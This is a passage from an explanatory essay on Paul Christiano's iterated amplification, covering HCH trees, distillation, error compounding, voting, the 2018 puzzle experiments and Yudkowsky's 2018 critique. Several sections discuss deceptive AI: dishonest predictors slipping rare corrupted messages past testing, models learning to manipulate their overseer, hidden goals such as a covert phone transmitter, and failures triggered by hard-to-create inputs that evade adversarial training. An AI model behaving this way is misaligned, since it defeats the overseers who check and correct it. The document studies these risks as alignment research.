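The tree also creates many chances for error. An imitator of Hugh that makes a serious mistake once in a thousand person-days would make about 1,111 of them in the six-level tree. Ought noted that a mistake by the person at the top makes the whole answer wrong, and that mistakes lower down can spread if the people who use the results aren't careful. In its review, Ought suggested letting workers go back and correct earlier parts of the tree, but left open how to make the whole system more reliable as it becomes more capable.

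Since nobody can run HCH itself, Christiano defined versions that developers might build. In one, a prediction algorithm predicts what a person would say after consulting that same algorithm. In another, a reinforcement learner gives the answer it predicts a person will rate highest, and the person can consult the learner before rating it. Neither version can be more capable than the algorithm it uses. His intuition was that the second version could probably make full use of the algorithm's abilities, but the first probably couldn't. He therefore expected that developers would lose some capability by choosing to copy people, even with a large tree. He also thought that more cautious people would make the system less capable but more likely to serve their interests.

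### A relativity textbook in a day

To show how demanding Ω is, Christiano imagined using it to write a very good textbook on general relativity. Each person in the tree has one day and has never encountered calculus. The obvious approaches all require at least one person to understand relativity, but it may be impossible to teach a beginner that much in a day. If so, the understanding has to be spread across many people who don't individually understand the theory but must together write individual sentences that explain it correctly. Christiano said this "sounds like a hard problem".

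The difficulty resembles that of the random function, because relativity may involve something that doesn't fit into one person's day. But relativity has a structure that the function lacks. A worker can check one line of algebra without knowing what the calculation is for, whereas examining part of a random string gives no information about the function's value on that string.

When cousin_it asked what a ten-level tree could do if each person had one day and could ask ten questions, Christiano guessed that it was "in the ballpark" of getting from no calculus to general relativity, at least if workers could use pointers. This tree is in the last row of the table and amounts to about three million years of work. He added that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. cousin_it replied that one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus, and asked what the people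 at each level would spend their day doing.

Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, comes closest to an answer. Zhu distinguished weak HCH, where people only ask and answer questions, from strong HCH, where they can also communicate directly and share an external memory. He thought weak HCH would struggle to work out how to build a rocket if nobody in the tree knew calculus. Strong HCH might manage it, because knowledge would build up in the shared memory as people worked on it like ants in a colony. He admitted he was still somewhat confused about the details.

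Zhu also argued that people underestimate what very long reflection can achieve. If a person with an IQ of 180 could prove Fermat's last theorem from arithmetic in 2,000 years, and each twenty-point drop in IQ made the work take a hundred times as long, then someone with an IQ of 120 could prove it in two billion years. A tree with ten questions per person and twelve levels below the top contains that much work. But Zhu's reasoner remembers what he has learned for two billion years, while the people in a tree start afresh each day. The argument therefore supports the claim that enough thinking can solve the problem, but doesn't show that the thinking can be divided into days.

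Workers' ability to simulate a computer doesn't close this gap. They could run a program that writes textbooks on relativity, but someone would first have to write that program, which is most of the task. People who move symbols according to rules also don't use their own judgement, so the system is only as trustworthy as the program they run. Zhu listed this among the open problems, asking whether one can break down every important task without "effectively implementing an aligned AGI built out of human transistors". If not, even an exact copy of a good person might be of little use as a component, because the person's goodness wouldn't affect the work.

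### Christiano's own verdict

Christiano gave two reasons why amplification should be easier than building a good AI from scratch: the designer starts with a policy only slightly weaker than the one required, and the amplified policy is allowed to be extremely inefficient. Shah doubted that the starting policy was much of an advantage. He argued that if one could efficiently turn any weak policy into a stronger one, one could start from a randomly initialized neural network and repeat the operation until the whole problem was solved, so amplification must be about as hard as solving it. He put more weight on the extra time and computation, and was fairly optimistic that a person who thought for long enough could reach what we would now consider superhuman performance.

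Christiano did not know how hard the problem was. People might already have good enough solutions, or it might "effectively be a restatement of the original problem" of value alignment. He thought the second outcome would still be informative, because it would mean that the difficulty of alignment has little to do with the algorithms that make machines intelligent. If researchers found an obstruction, the next step would be to ask whether good behaviour can be sensibly defined for the policies above it. A commenter called rmoehn found this circular, since one needs some notion of good behaviour to say which policies lie above the obstruction. rmoehn supposed that Christiano meant to amplify until progress stopped and then treat all the policies out of reach as lying above the obstruction, without knowing what they were like.

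Christiano concluded in the post that capability amplification looked less tractable than the other research problems he had outlined, and was unlikely to be a good direction for machine learning researchers interested in alignment. He recommended it to people with a philosophical bent. This greatly surprised Liam Donovan, who read the post as part of a series on Christiano's approach, because the rest of the series had led him to expect a tractable problem and an excellent research direction.

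Christiano suggested that researchers start by experimenting with people. They could take A to be a person thinking for an hour and look for ways to organise many such people so that together they do better. This is partly the general problem of human collaboration, but he wanted researchers to concentrate on the cases where he expected amplification to fail. He was most interested in the case where a concept is slightly too complicated for any one person to understand. He also proposed a related problem that might be easier to study, in which people have to evaluate experts' arguments quickly. He suspected that this was only superficially easier than solving problems from scratch, because a group that can reliably tell good arguments from bad ones will find it much easier to construct good ones.

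## 2017 to 2020: Alternating amplification with training

A tree of people with six levels below the top needs about three thousand years of work to answer one question. To avoid this, Christiano proposed building the tree one level at a time and training a fast model after each level. The model learns to give in seconds the answers that took the level a day to produce, and copies of it then serve as the helpers in the next level. Distillation means training a fast model to reproduce the behaviour of a slower system, and Christiano called the whole cycle iterated distillation and amplification, or IDA.

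### One round of the cycle

In the notation of *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, an essay critical of the idea, H is the person, A[n] is the model after n rounds, and

A[n+1] = Distil(Amplify(H, A[n]))

Amplify(H, A[n]) is a person, H, working with several copies of the current model, A[n]. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of a city choosing between two designs for its public transport. H asks one copy which design will cost more, another which will serve more people, and a third what could go wrong with each, then weighs the replies and writes an answer. The developers record the question and answer, repeat this with many other questions, and train A[n+1] to answer the questions directly. In the next round, H puts the sub-questions to A[n+1], which can now estimate the cost about as well as H could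 with the help of A[n]. This works only if the training questions include the kinds of sub-questions that H will ask.

Nobody marks these answers right or wrong, so the only standard is what H does with the replies, including how H weighs cost against coverage. Christiano and colleagues hoped the model would learn such value judgements as it became more skilled.

Suppose H spends a day on each question and asks ten sub-questions, and A[0] answers as H would after a day alone. A[1] then stands in for a tree with one level below the top, A[2] for one with two, and A[6] for the six-level tree, though H has never spent more than a day on any question. This example assumes that training loses nothing, which is unrealistic, since a model that answers in seconds has to compress work that took far longer. The compression also hides the work, because an inspector could read every message in a tree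 of people, but A[6] gives only an answer. It may also have reached that answer by a different method from the one H would have used.

### A game with a winner

In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, published in October 2017, Christiano found a working example of the cycle in AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program that taught itself the board game Go. The program learns two functions of the current position, one that suggests moves and one that predicts who will win. To choose a move, it runs 1,600 steps of a search through possible continuations, guided by both functions. Training then adjusts the first function to predict the move the search chose, and the second to predict the actual winner. Better suggestions make the next search stronger, which in turn produces better moves for training.

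In IDA, the person working with copies of the model takes the place of AlphaGo Zero's search. Christiano described AlphaGo Zero as repeatedly applying a procedure that improves a policy until the procedure can improve it no further. He argued that if someone found a procedure that improved a policy without making it less trustworthy, the same kind of training might produce a very capable system that was still trustworthy. He wrote that a search for ways to achieve some simple goal in the real world would not qualify, but that letting a well-meaning policy "think longer" might.

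In a 2018 critique, which MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) published with Christiano's replies, Yudkowsky pointed out that IDA lacks the outside criterion that guides training in Go. The rules of Go determine who has won, regardless of the program's own evaluation, and this keeps the training directed at winning. Yudkowsky imagined a network that plays slightly better Go the longer it runs. An engineer trains a second network to jump straight to the internal state that the first reaches after 100 steps, starts the first network from that state, and repeats the process. If the original network can't keep improving by running longer, the cycle will stop producing better play, and the engineer can't tell from the cycle itself whether the play is getting better or worse. Yudkowsky concluded that amplification works only if the thing being amplified could become very smart by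 itself, given enough time.

Christiano accepted that amplification can do no better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He didn't consider this a strong objection, because he expected people, even those with little time each, to converge eventually on good enough answers. In the comments on his 2017 post, he also agreed that AlphaGo Zero was "better-grounded" than iterated amplification in general and more likely to be stable, which he said was part of the reason for running some experiments.

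### Five puzzles

Christiano and colleagues' 2018 experiments tested whether training would remain stable when the model learned from a system built out of itself. They used five puzzles with known answers, but the amplified model did not receive the answers during training. A short hand-written program stood in for H. It could break up each question and look up elementary facts about the puzzle.

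| Puzzle | Question | How H breaks it up | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated shuffles | Where is an item after up to 63 identical shuffles of 64 items? | Ask where it is after half the shuffles, then ask again from there | 7,000 |
| Chained definitions | What is the value of x, if x is defined in terms of y and z, and so on? | Ask for the values of y and z, then look up the result | 6,000 |
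| Labelled groups | What label does the group containing this point have? | Ask for a point nearer to the labelled one, then ask for that point's label | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from s to t in a network of 64 points? | Ask for the first point on the way, then for the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Pattern sums | What is the total value of all the six-digit binary strings that fit a pattern with blanks? | Fill the first blank with 0 and then with 1, ask for both totals and add them | 10,000 |

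In the first puzzle, the model initially gives random answers. H can work out two or three shuffles without the model by looking up one shuffle at a time, so the model first learns to answer those questions. H can then use the model's answers to work out four to seven shuffles, and so on up to 63. To find the shortest path, H asks the model for a good first step, compares the reply with a randomly chosen neighbouring point, and keeps whichever the model estimates is closer to the destination. This helps only slightly, but that is enough for the model to learn from.

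The model was a variant of the Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. A second network learned to imitate H from records of H's decisions. It generated most of the training data so that the real H, which would be a person in practice, had less to do. The two networks trained at the same time, and the puzzles grew from 8 to 64 elements as accuracy improved.

For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of model by ordinary supervised learning on correct answers. Amplification solved all five puzzles with at worst a modest slowdown. It took about twice as much computation per question, because the system had to generate its own training answers. Supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers, whereas amplification needed only the thousands of calls to H shown in the table. The researchers expected realistic tasks to require far more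 examples, but they thought that learning to break up problems would still take far fewer than learning to solve them.

This is good evidence that such training can be stable without an outside measure of success, but much weaker evidence that it would work with people. The researchers wrote that the experiments did not show whether humans can break up interesting real-world tasks. The hand-written H never made a bad decomposition and had no motives, so the experiments could not show whether a person's trustworthiness survives repeated training. The lookups also gave the system true facts about each puzzle, while a city planner's sub-questions seldom end in facts that anyone can look up.

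### Copying the larger system or seeking its approval

In the experiments, the model learned to predict the amplified system's answers. The researchers suspected that in many important applications they would instead use the amplified system to define a reward and train the model to maximise it. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) treats these as separate proposals: imitative amplification, in which the next model tries to answer as the person and the copies would, and approval-based amplification, in which it tries to give the answer they would rate highest.

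Hubinger thought the imitative version had a fairly clear target. With unlimited data, computing power and training time, it would approach HCH, the endless tree of people consulting people. All the optimisation in the tree would come from people whom developers can choose and instruct, though those people might still carry out a bad policy by accident or on purpose. He expected imitation of human language to be competitive for intellectual work such as general decision-making, but not for fine motor control. It would also fall short on hard problems if they require flashes of insight that a tree of people can't reproduce.

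Hubinger was less sure that training would produce a model that aims at this target. One remedy is to have the person and the copies inspect the model whenever its target changes. Another is to make the result of the inspection part of the training, and he paired approval-based amplification with this second remedy. But the model has to compress what the amplified system does to compete with other methods, and this may make it more capable than the system that inspects it. Hubinger also wanted the model to judge an answer only by how closely it matches the target, not by its consequences. A model that took consequences into account might give simpler and less useful answers, because a person who reads simple answers is easier to predict.

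Christiano preferred training by approval to training by imitation. According to Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, people often mistakenly think that IDA consists only of repeated imitation. Imitation mainly gets each new model started, and most of the assurance comes from rewarding the model for actions that the amplified system approves of. Because examining an action thoroughly takes a lot of work, the amplified system does so only rarely and at random, but it heavily penalises any sign of subversion. Zhu described amplification as two steps forward and distillation as one step back, so that each new model is weaker than the system that audits it.

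Distillation can't be exact with either method, because a fast model can't match a day's work by a person and ten assistants on every question. The familiar weakness of each method therefore returns. An inexact imitator may copy the wrong things, as the block-stacking robot did, and a model trained to get approval may find answers that the overseer rates too highly.

Imitation can lead to the same danger indirectly. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* describes an H who asks several copies for a plan and stops as soon as one produces a plan that H likes. A model that imitates this whole process will learn to find such plans as quickly as possible. The essay argues that after a few more rounds, the models could be extremely good at manipulating H, even though no one trained them on a reward. The safety of imitative amplification therefore depends on how H uses the copies as well as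 on how well the model imitates the result.

The essay also objects to the phrase "preserving alignment". A spam filter is aligned while it can only filter messages, but that tells us little about how it would behave with control of the mail server. Each round of IDA gives the new model harder tasks and more options, so showing that it is still safe on the old tasks is not enough.

Restricting distillation to methods that people can trust may also slow development. In the comments on *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, a reader, Ofer, gave a 5% chance that a company could build an aligned general AI with a narrow version of IDA in at most twice the time it would need for an unrestricted one, and a 30% chance that it could do so in at most ten times as long. Christiano had been more hopeful in 2017, when he put the chance that the basic strategy could eventually train state-of-the-art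 agents safely at perhaps as high as 50%.

### Errors across copies

An error rate of one in 10,000 would be excellent for a person, but in a tree of 1,111,111 calls it would produce about 111 errors, and the chance of having none would be about 1 in 10⁴⁸. For a 90% chance of no errors, each call would need an error rate of about one in ten million.

With IDA, nobody runs the tree, but errors can still build up. Suppose H makes no mistakes, but one wrong reply from any of the ten copies makes the answer wrong. If the model is wrong once in 10,000 questions, the amplified system is wrong about once in 1,000. Even a model that copies that system perfectly will copy its errors. The error rate is about one in 100 after two rounds, almost one in ten after three, and nearly two thirds after four.

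This calculation is pessimistic because many mistakes don't matter and H will notice some of them. In the 2018 experiments, for example, H returned a question mark when the replies contradicted each other. Christiano and colleagues still measured a mild form of the effect in the shuffling puzzle. The model was always somewhat less accurate than the amplified system it was learning from, and the amplified system was slightly less accurate than the model had been on questions one level easier, because each of the amplified system's answers depended on several correct replies.

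Motives might degrade in the same way. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* concedes that if assistants delegated oversight to one another through 100 layers, the last one would by default have a very distorted idea of what the user cares about. Christiano's answer was to aim for corrigibility, which he expected to be self-correcting. A corrigible assistant helps people notice and fix its mistakes, and is very cautious about whether it is really being helpful. He thought that a somewhat corrigible assistant would want to become more corrigible, so small errors would shrink from one round to the next. If that is true, the first copy doesn't have to be very accurate. But Zhu reports that Christiano accepted that corrigibility might be unlearnable or fragile, in which case he would be far more pessimistic about the whole agenda.

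### Voting

Engineers make computers reliable by repeating a calculation and taking the majority result. Christiano hoped to do something similar with assistants, and called it reliability amplification. If three copies are each wrong 1% of the time, independently of each other, the chance that at least two are wrong is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298

or about 0.03%.

Suppose H puts each of the ten sub-questions to three copies and takes the majority answer. If the copies are wrong 1% of the time, H's answer is wrong only about 0.3% of the time, instead of 10%. But distillation adds errors too. If it adds 0.5 percentage points in every round, the model's error rate settles at about 0.6%. If it adds a full percentage point, the error rate rises slowly for about ten rounds and then quickly, and after fourteen rounds more than half the answers are wrong. In this simple model, voting lets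 developers use imperfect copies only if distillation adds less than about 0.8 points per round.

All of this assumes that the copies make their mistakes independently, but copies of one trained model differ only in the random choices they make while writing an answer. If the model always gets the same 1% of questions wrong, three copies will agree on the wrong answer to those questions every time, and the error rate will stay at 1%. On a question that each copy gets wrong 60% of the time, a majority vote among three raises the error rate to 65%.

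In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano imagined that he might have an urge to watch the world burn on one day in a million. A large group of his copies would be very unlikely to contain two with the urge on the same day, so he thought a group could probably be made much safer than any one member. But some situations could affect every copy at once. He treated this as a separate problem, security amplification, which *Paul's research agenda FAQ* describes as reducing the set of questions that would make the whole group "go insane".

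Open-ended work is also harder to vote on than arithmetic. If a question has 99 good answers and one bad one, three honest copies will probably give three different answers, so none will have a majority. Christiano therefore proposed that the copies discuss the question, each suggest an action, and then vote on which suggestions they approve of. This works only if the copies are about equally capable. With an error rate of 1%, the chance that a group of three includes at least one bad copy is almost 3%. If that copy is much more capable than the others, it may be able to persuade them, and the group would then be less reliable than a single copy.

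### Longer reasoning and outside checks

Voting has since worked on a very large scale in a favourable case. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used a small, cheap language model, gpt-4.1-mini, to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between three pegs and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to the model proposed one move, given only the overall strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The system repeated the call for each move until one answer was three votes ahead of every other, and it solved the puzzle without an error.

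If each call is right with probability p, and only one wrong answer competes with the right one, a lead of k votes gives the right answer with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

If a model is wrong once in a thousand calls, requiring a lead of three votes reduces the error rate to about one in a billion per move, which leaves about a 0.1% chance of any error in the whole puzzle. The system has to vote on every move to keep the amount of computation practical. If each call produced a long series of moves, two calls would hardly ever agree on the whole series, and the researchers calculated that the computation needed would grow exponentially with the length of the series.

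The errors were not fully independent. When the researchers accepted very long answers and repaired badly formatted ones, far more moves started with two wrong votes than independence would predict. Discarding such answers reduced the problem, because excessive length and bad formatting are often signs that the model's reasoning has gone wrong. Even then, one move took 18 rounds of voting. The experiment was a favourable case because the researchers supplied the strategy and the division into steps, and each step had one correct answer. They also didn't train a model on the results, so they tested amplification and voting without distillation.

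Developers now train language models on the products of their own longer reasoning. A model makes many attempts at a problem in mathematics or programming, and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. The next version starts better and can use its extra thinking time to solve harder problems. This resembles IDA, with long reasoning replacing the person and the copies. The main difference is that, for many of these problems, a program checks the answers by comparing them with a known solution or running the code against tests, so the training has an outside criterion, like winning at Go. Such a check does not require anyone to trust the reasoning, but it also does not reward the model for reasoning as a trustworthy person would. No such program exists for the city's choice between two transport designs, so a person or another model has to judge the answers. If the judge is a copy of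 the model that wrote them, it may well make the same mistakes.

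## 2018: Yudkowsky's argument that close imitation is harder than superhuman skill

Every model that IDA trains is an inexact copy of a slower system, so whether the method works depends on how much error it can tolerate. Yudkowsky wrote down his objections in March 2018, and MIRI published them that May with Christiano's replies inserted between the paragraphs. In about half of the essay, Yudkowsky asks whether many limited workers can stay trustworthy as a group when none of them understands the whole task. The other half is about the copies. He argued that only a dangerously powerful machine could make a copy accurate enough to preserve a person's decency, and that a cruder copy would lose it. He warned that he might be attacking a straw man, and on this half he partly was, because Christiano accepted much of the argument but denied that his plan needed copies that accurate.

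### Solving the cube and nothing else

The two agreed about what an exact copy would achieve. Yudkowsky used the Rubik's Cube program that secretly sends phone signals to illustrate what he called the X-and-only-X problem. X is what the developer wants and can test, such as solving cubes in few moves, and Y is any harmful extra, such as the signals. X is easy to score, but the developer wants a program optimised for X and nothing else. Nobody can write a simple score for that, because the possible Ys are endless and many don't affect how the program solves cubes.

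Yudkowsky didn't think the problem was insoluble, but he worried about the delay it would cause. A careless team can score X and let the training run, while a careful team has to solve new basic problems first. He thought it extremely plausible that such difficulties would together add two years to a careful project.

Christiano described the mechanism slightly differently. He wrote that reinforcement learning optimises a system only for X but may produce a system that pursues Y, whose actions then serve both. On this account, a developer can't remove Y by correcting the score, because Y was never part of the score.

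An exact copy of an honest programmer would avoid all this. Christiano agreed, but he considered exact imitation implausible and said his approach didn't rely on it. So it mattered how quickly the protection would disappear as the copy got worse.

### Near by which measure?

Yudkowsky thought this depended on what makes the copy "near" the original, and he considered three cases.

Closeness could be measured by Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between outputs written as lists of numbers. Yudkowsky expected this kind of closeness to quickly stop offering protection if a clever adversary chose the differences. For example, changing one "<" to ">" in a 100,000-character program can change whether a payment needs approval, although the two versions are almost identical by this measure.

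Suppose instead that the copy behaves exactly like Christiano with five fewer IQ points. Yudkowsky thought this would be pretty safe, because a slightly duller Christiano is no more likely to hide a transmitter. But the lower IQ must be the only difference, and the developers must know that it is. Tests of skill can't establish this, because a copy that scores a little below Christiano on every exam may also be dishonest once in a million answers.

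In the last case, the copy passes the Turing test, meaning that a human judge can't tell it from a person. Yudkowsky thought that passing did not rule out harms a human would fail to detect. A judge would notice a threat in the copy's messages, but not a pattern of memory accesses that happens to broadcast on a phone frequency.

A small KL divergence protects better than a Turing test, because it limits how often an imitator does things the person would never do, including harms that no judge could spot.

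A commenter on *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* wanted to distinguish harmful plans disguised as harmless ones from undetectable imperfections in general. If the real Christiano would never disguise a harmful plan, a copy that did so would be grossly inaccurate, and a high-fidelity copy is by assumption not. This is a good reply if the copy's errors come from a vague understanding of the person, since even that would represent an honest man as fairly honest. But it fails if something inside the machine chooses where the errors fall, because one lie in a million messages hardly counts as an error by most measures.

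### Shusaku and the pocket calculator

Yudkowsky thought it obvious that exact imitation is in general harder than superior skill, though he had learned to expect that others might not.

He gave the example of Shusaku, a Japanese Go master of the nineteenth century. A program can beat Shusaku with any moves better than his, but to convince a scholar that it is Shusaku, it has to find the moves he would have chosen, including the bad ones. One reader of the essay noted that there are many ways to be as skilled as someone, but few, perhaps only one, to be indistinguishable from them.

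His other example was a pocket calculator. A person is much smarter than a calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper, because that would take all the calculator's abilities as well as the person's own. Yudkowsky inferred that a machine that could pass a strict Turing test would probably be smarter than anyone on Earth, because it would need every ability a human can show during the test on top of its own.

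The Go example is good evidence that superhuman skill can arrive before exact imitation. AlphaGo Zero became superhuman by playing against itself, whereas a program can learn to copy Shusaku only from records of his games, and there will be no new ones. The calculator is weaker evidence that an imitator must be smarter than its target. A person struggles to copy a calculator because brains are slow at arithmetic, but an identical calculator copies it perfectly without being any smarter. An exact imitator of a person must be able to do whatever the person can do, but whether it also has formidable abilities of its own depends on how developers build and train it.

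Christiano wrote that he totally agreed, and that this was why nobody could rely on perfect imitation to solve X-and-only-X. He put his hopes in informed oversight (judging a model's action with access to how the model arrived at it) and reliability (good behaviour even on the worst inputs). He added that if someone convinced him either was impossible, he would be largely convinced he was doomed.

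### Too strong to trust or too crude to help

Yudkowsky argued that the difficulty of imitation creates a dilemma. If the copy has to be perfect, the learner's hypotheses must include systems equivalent to entire human brains. He saw no way such a learner could be less than a superintelligence. Developers could therefore build dangerous AI some time before they could build a perfect imitator, and somebody might do so in the interval. Amplification couldn't make the imitator safe, because it can't start until the imitator exists. The developers would have to get a faithful copy of a person out of an unaligned superintelligence.

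They would have to confine the machine extremely strictly. They couldn't even let it choose which questions to ask people while it learned about them, so it would have to learn from a fixed set of examples. They might instead trust the machine because some earlier method had already aligned it, but Yudkowsky asked why they wouldn't then use that method to align a powerful AI directly.

If the copy can be imperfect, a weaker AI might be enough. Yudkowsky feared that developers would have to lower the standard so far that what they were copying was no longer very intelligent, or human, or known to be aligned. He thought that even copying a person with an IQ of 90 who thinks for one day, well enough for the copy to stay decent inside an enormous bureaucracy, would take an AI smart enough to deceive its developers. That AI would also be capable of powerful feats of engineering, unless it could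 somehow simulate human engineers without being able to do engineering itself. In later rounds, the AI would also have to imitate whole amplified systems.

Christiano denied that a cruder imitation must be less trustworthy. He wanted imitations that might "mess up all over the place" but never engage in what he called problematic optimisation, such as working towards a hidden goal Y. He thought that, with good enough oversight and reliability, a model could be much dumber than the person it copied without being less aligned. The lost competence would be a separate problem for amplification to handle.

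One commenter accused Christiano of self-delusion for claiming to have removed the pressure towards misalignment. He replied that removing it was his goal, and named several sources of pressure he was still struggling with, including people who optimise deliberately in order to compete and ideas that spread through the group because they are good at spreading.

The first half of the dilemma is sound, because a method that needs a perfect imitator can't be what makes that imitator safe. The second half depends on how powerful a machine must be to imitate a human with a given fidelity. Neither man had measurements of this, so Yudkowsky was relying on intuition, as Christiano was when he hoped that a much less intelligent copy could still be safe.

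### Seven million days of testing

A dangerous learner might still be useful if developers could catch it cheating. As Yudkowsky understood it, Christiano had suggested training a million predictors, diverse enough that at least one would have no goal except to predict faithfully. Developers would look for questions on which the predictors disagreed, put those questions to a real person, and remove the predictors that had answered badly. If a dishonest predictor behaved well for years and then attacked, the developers would pause the system at that point and test again.

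Yudkowsky estimated how many tests this would take. Suppose a huge bureaucracy of simulated people sends 10¹⁵ messages, and a dishonest predictor tries to corrupt 10⁹ of them. For each of these, it gives a probability of one in a million to a message it chooses, so about a thousand corrupted messages are sent. Because probabilities add up to one, it must lower the total probability of the messages the person might really send by one millionth. If an honest predictor gives the person's actual message a probability of p, the dishonest one gives it 0.999999p.

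For each test, a person thinks for a day and produces the real message. The test multiplies the dishonest predictor's odds, relative to the honest one, by 0.999999. After n tests, the factor is

(1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ ≈ e^(−n / 1,000,000)

| Tests | Dishonest predictor's odds against the honest one | Years of one person's work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 to 2.7 | 2,700 |
| 6.9 million | 1 to 1,000 | 19,000 |
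| 13.8 million | 1 to 1,000,000 | 38,000 |

Yudkowsky thought developers would need about 14 million tests, because some dishonest predictors would get lucky. For example, a predictor could assign all its probability to its guesses about ten events that are as unpredictable as coin tosses. About one predictor in 1,024 would get all ten right and gain a factor of 1,024 over an honest predictor, which gives each outcome a probability of one half. Out of a million predictors, nearly a thousand would start with this advantage, and it would take another seven million tests to cancel it. He suspected that developers would need 14 million tests for each bad predictor.

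The arithmetic is correct if the only evidence is what the person sends. The person never sends the fake messages, so each test can show only that the dishonest predictor assigned slightly too little probability to a real message. The estimate also assumes that developers know where the predictors disagree. If they tested messages at random, only one in a million would be a target, so they would need seven trillion tests instead of seven million. Yudkowsky supposed that each predictor would output a table of the probability of every possible message. No physical computer could store that table, because there are about 10¹⁴³ possible messages of just a hundred letters and spaces.

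Christiano's best guess was that a small fixed number of tests per bad predictor would be enough under plausible assumptions, but he called this a tricky maths problem and did not give a method. One possibility is to keep the dishonest predictor and, as in KWIK learning, ask the person whenever another predictor rates its message as far too unlikely. As long as an honest predictor remained, it would flag the fake messages, and the person would have to answer about a thousand questions. A predictor that kept flagging innocent messages would soon lose credibility, because the person would in fact send them.

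Yudkowsky saw no obvious way to apply the original scheme to imperfect imitations, and a comparison shows why. The honest but clumsy imitator that asks for confirmation 80% of the time instead of 90% loses an average of 0.053 bits per test. A dishonest predictor that is otherwise perfect loses 0.0000014 bits. The honest one falls behind about 37,000 times as fast, and fewer than 200 tests would typically put it 1,000 to 1 behind. Developers who kept the best predictors would therefore discard it in favour of the dishonest one. Christiano thought this was probably another tricky maths problem of the kind that usually turns out to be either impossible or much easier than the rest of alignment.

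By then, Christiano had already lost faith in large ensembles. He agreed that a millionfold slowdown would be fatal, and thought an approach with even a tenfold slowdown was almost totally doomed. He had hoped to represent many predictors implicitly, without running them all, but had become quite pessimistic about this, partly because he thought a million predictors would be too few. He said he had only ever offered the ensemble as one possible approach. Yudkowsky's estimate is therefore a strong argument against a scheme that Christiano no longer favoured.

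### Conditions for imperfect copies

Yudkowsky then set out what would make him take a practical interest in amplification. He let D stand for the degree of imperfection that a scheme allows. A D-imitation is a copy with that much imperfection. In a DD-imitation, developers repeatedly build systems out of D-imitations and then train new D-imitations of those systems. He would have to believe all of the following:

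- Before unaligned AI ends the world, developers can build AIs powerful enough to learn D-imitations and DD-imitations.
- Both kinds of imitation reliably preserve the goodness of the people they copy.
- D-imitations can together perform a pivotal act, meaning one that changes the world enough to end the danger from unaligned AI, and the goodness of the parts makes the whole good. DD-imitations preserve this property.
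- Developers can either trust one powerful AI to imitate faithfully, or get faithful imitations from many AIs that they mostly can't trust.

If developers chose the many untrusted AIs, Yudkowsky wanted a method that used no impossible tables and slowed the work down by about twenty times instead of a million. The method also couldn't rely on a trusted AI to judge the others unless someone could say where that AI would come from. Finally, it should need only about a hundred carefully vetted people, which he already thought was a lot to ask. A hundred people would take almost four centuries to complete 14 million one-day tests. He would accept millions of samples if someone could show how mostly untrusted people could form a trustworthy bureaucracy, and how governments could be trusted to run it. Christiano replied that needing a million people wouldn't be a dealbreaker, and that the disagreement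 was almost entirely technical.

The list is demanding because one value of D has to satisfy every condition. A fairly weak AI can learn the imitations if D is large, but they may not preserve much goodness, whereas a small D may preserve more but require a stronger AI. Yudkowsky complained more generally that Christiano's answers solved one difficulty at a time and seemed to make others worse, and that he had never seen a consistent set of choices for which the whole scheme worked. He concluded that any attempt would either never get started, fail because the AIs were too weak, or kill everyone because they were superintelligent. His request for a consistent set of choices is fair, but the failure to produce one by 2018 doesn't prove that none exists.

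One reader thought Christiano could allow a fairly large D, because the copies only had to be corrigible assistants that were useful and avoided catastrophes. He and Christiano had discussed a thought experiment in which humans do their best to assist some aliens. Christiano thought the aliens could train the humans to help significantly without causing a disaster. The reader had doubted this, because humans wouldn't know countless details of alien life, but he had become more hopeful. He argued that there aren't many ways to cause an existential catastrophe and that most are easy to recognise in advance. However, the humans in the thought experiment already want to help, and producing that wish in a machine, rather than something merely close to it, may be the hardest part.

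### Oversight instead of fidelity

Christiano hoped to solve X-and-only-X in two steps, and neither requires a model to resemble a person closely.

The first is informed oversight. In the Rubik's Cube example, a reviewer who sees only the program might miss the transmitter. A smarter reviewer who can also see why the model included each memory access has a better chance of finding it. Christiano suggested generating these explanations with a second model that shares weights (the numbers a neural network learns in training) with the first. Sharing weights may give the second model access to information the first has learned, but developers must still train it to report that information honestly.

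The second step is to find the situations in which a model is especially likely to do something terrible, or to show that no such situations exist. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, a later development of this idea, adopts Christiano's notion of acceptable behaviour, under which we can be happy with a model that always behaves acceptably and achieves a high reward on average. This divides fidelity into two requirements. Developers can tolerate clumsiness, which lowers the average, but the model must never do anything unacceptable. An excellent copy of a person that lied once in a million messages would therefore fail, even though a poor copy could meet both requirements.

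Christiano considered three techniques promising. In adversarial training, an adversary searches for inputs that make the model misbehave, and developers train the model on whatever it finds. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, an interview from August 2019, he said that this seemed close to working but faced a formal obstruction. A model might misbehave only under a condition that is easy to check but hard to create, such as when its input contains the two prime factors of some enormous number. The model can check the factors with one multiplication, but an adversary that can't find them can't produce the input that triggers the failure.

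Verification aims to prove that no input leads to a catastrophe. To get around the obstacle, Christiano suggested testing the model on "pseudo inputs", so that the adversary only has to show how the model could conceivably do something bad. But a proof also needs an exact definition of "bad", which nobody has. He thought a slow, trusted model of the overseer might take the place of that definition.

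The third technique is transparency, or interpretability, which means examining what happens inside the model. Researchers might find the part that checks for the prime factors even if they couldn't supply the factors themselves. Christiano argued that training makes a part of a model intelligent only if that part does something during training, so any intelligent misbehaviour would have to use parts that also run on the training data, where researchers can watch them.

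*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022) tested the first technique in practice. One model suggested text, and a second filtered out suggestions in which somebody got injured. People used a software tool to help them look for injuries the filter had missed, and the researchers used these failures to improve the filter. This tests how well people can find failures they are able to construct, so it can't show what to do about the prime factors.

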